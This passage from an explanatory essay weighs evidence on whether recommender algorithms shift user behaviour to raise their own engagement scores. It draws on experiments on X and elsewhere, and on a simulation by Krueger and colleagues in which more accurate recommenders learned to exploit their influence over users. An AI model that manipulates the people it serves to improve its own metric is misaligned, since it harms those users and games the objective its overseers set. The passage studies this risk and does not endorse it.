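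The small effects on attitudes are good news about polarization, but they are weak evidence that a recommender cannot influence its own score, because that score depends on behaviour. Behaviour changed more readily in several of these studies. The sleep campaign increased late-night use by almost 15 percent, Liu and colleagues' recommendations altered viewing within half an hour, and X's algorithm changed whom people followed. Such changes could raise a recommender's score a great deal without altering anybody's politics.

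None of the experiments shows a recommender changing people because doing so raised its score. X's algorithm may have made users' views more conservative as a side effect of promoting posts that got attention. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare recommenders that differ only in whether their training or selection takes account of later changes in users, as Krueger and colleagues did in simulation.

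The results also come from the recommenders companies use now, which may be far from the best possible optimizers of engagement. Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings were meant to reduce polarization, yet they increased the time people spent on X by an average of 0.32 minutes a day. X's own ranking was therefore probably not making full use of its influence over users. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, the more accurate recommenders were the ones that learned to use their influence over users.
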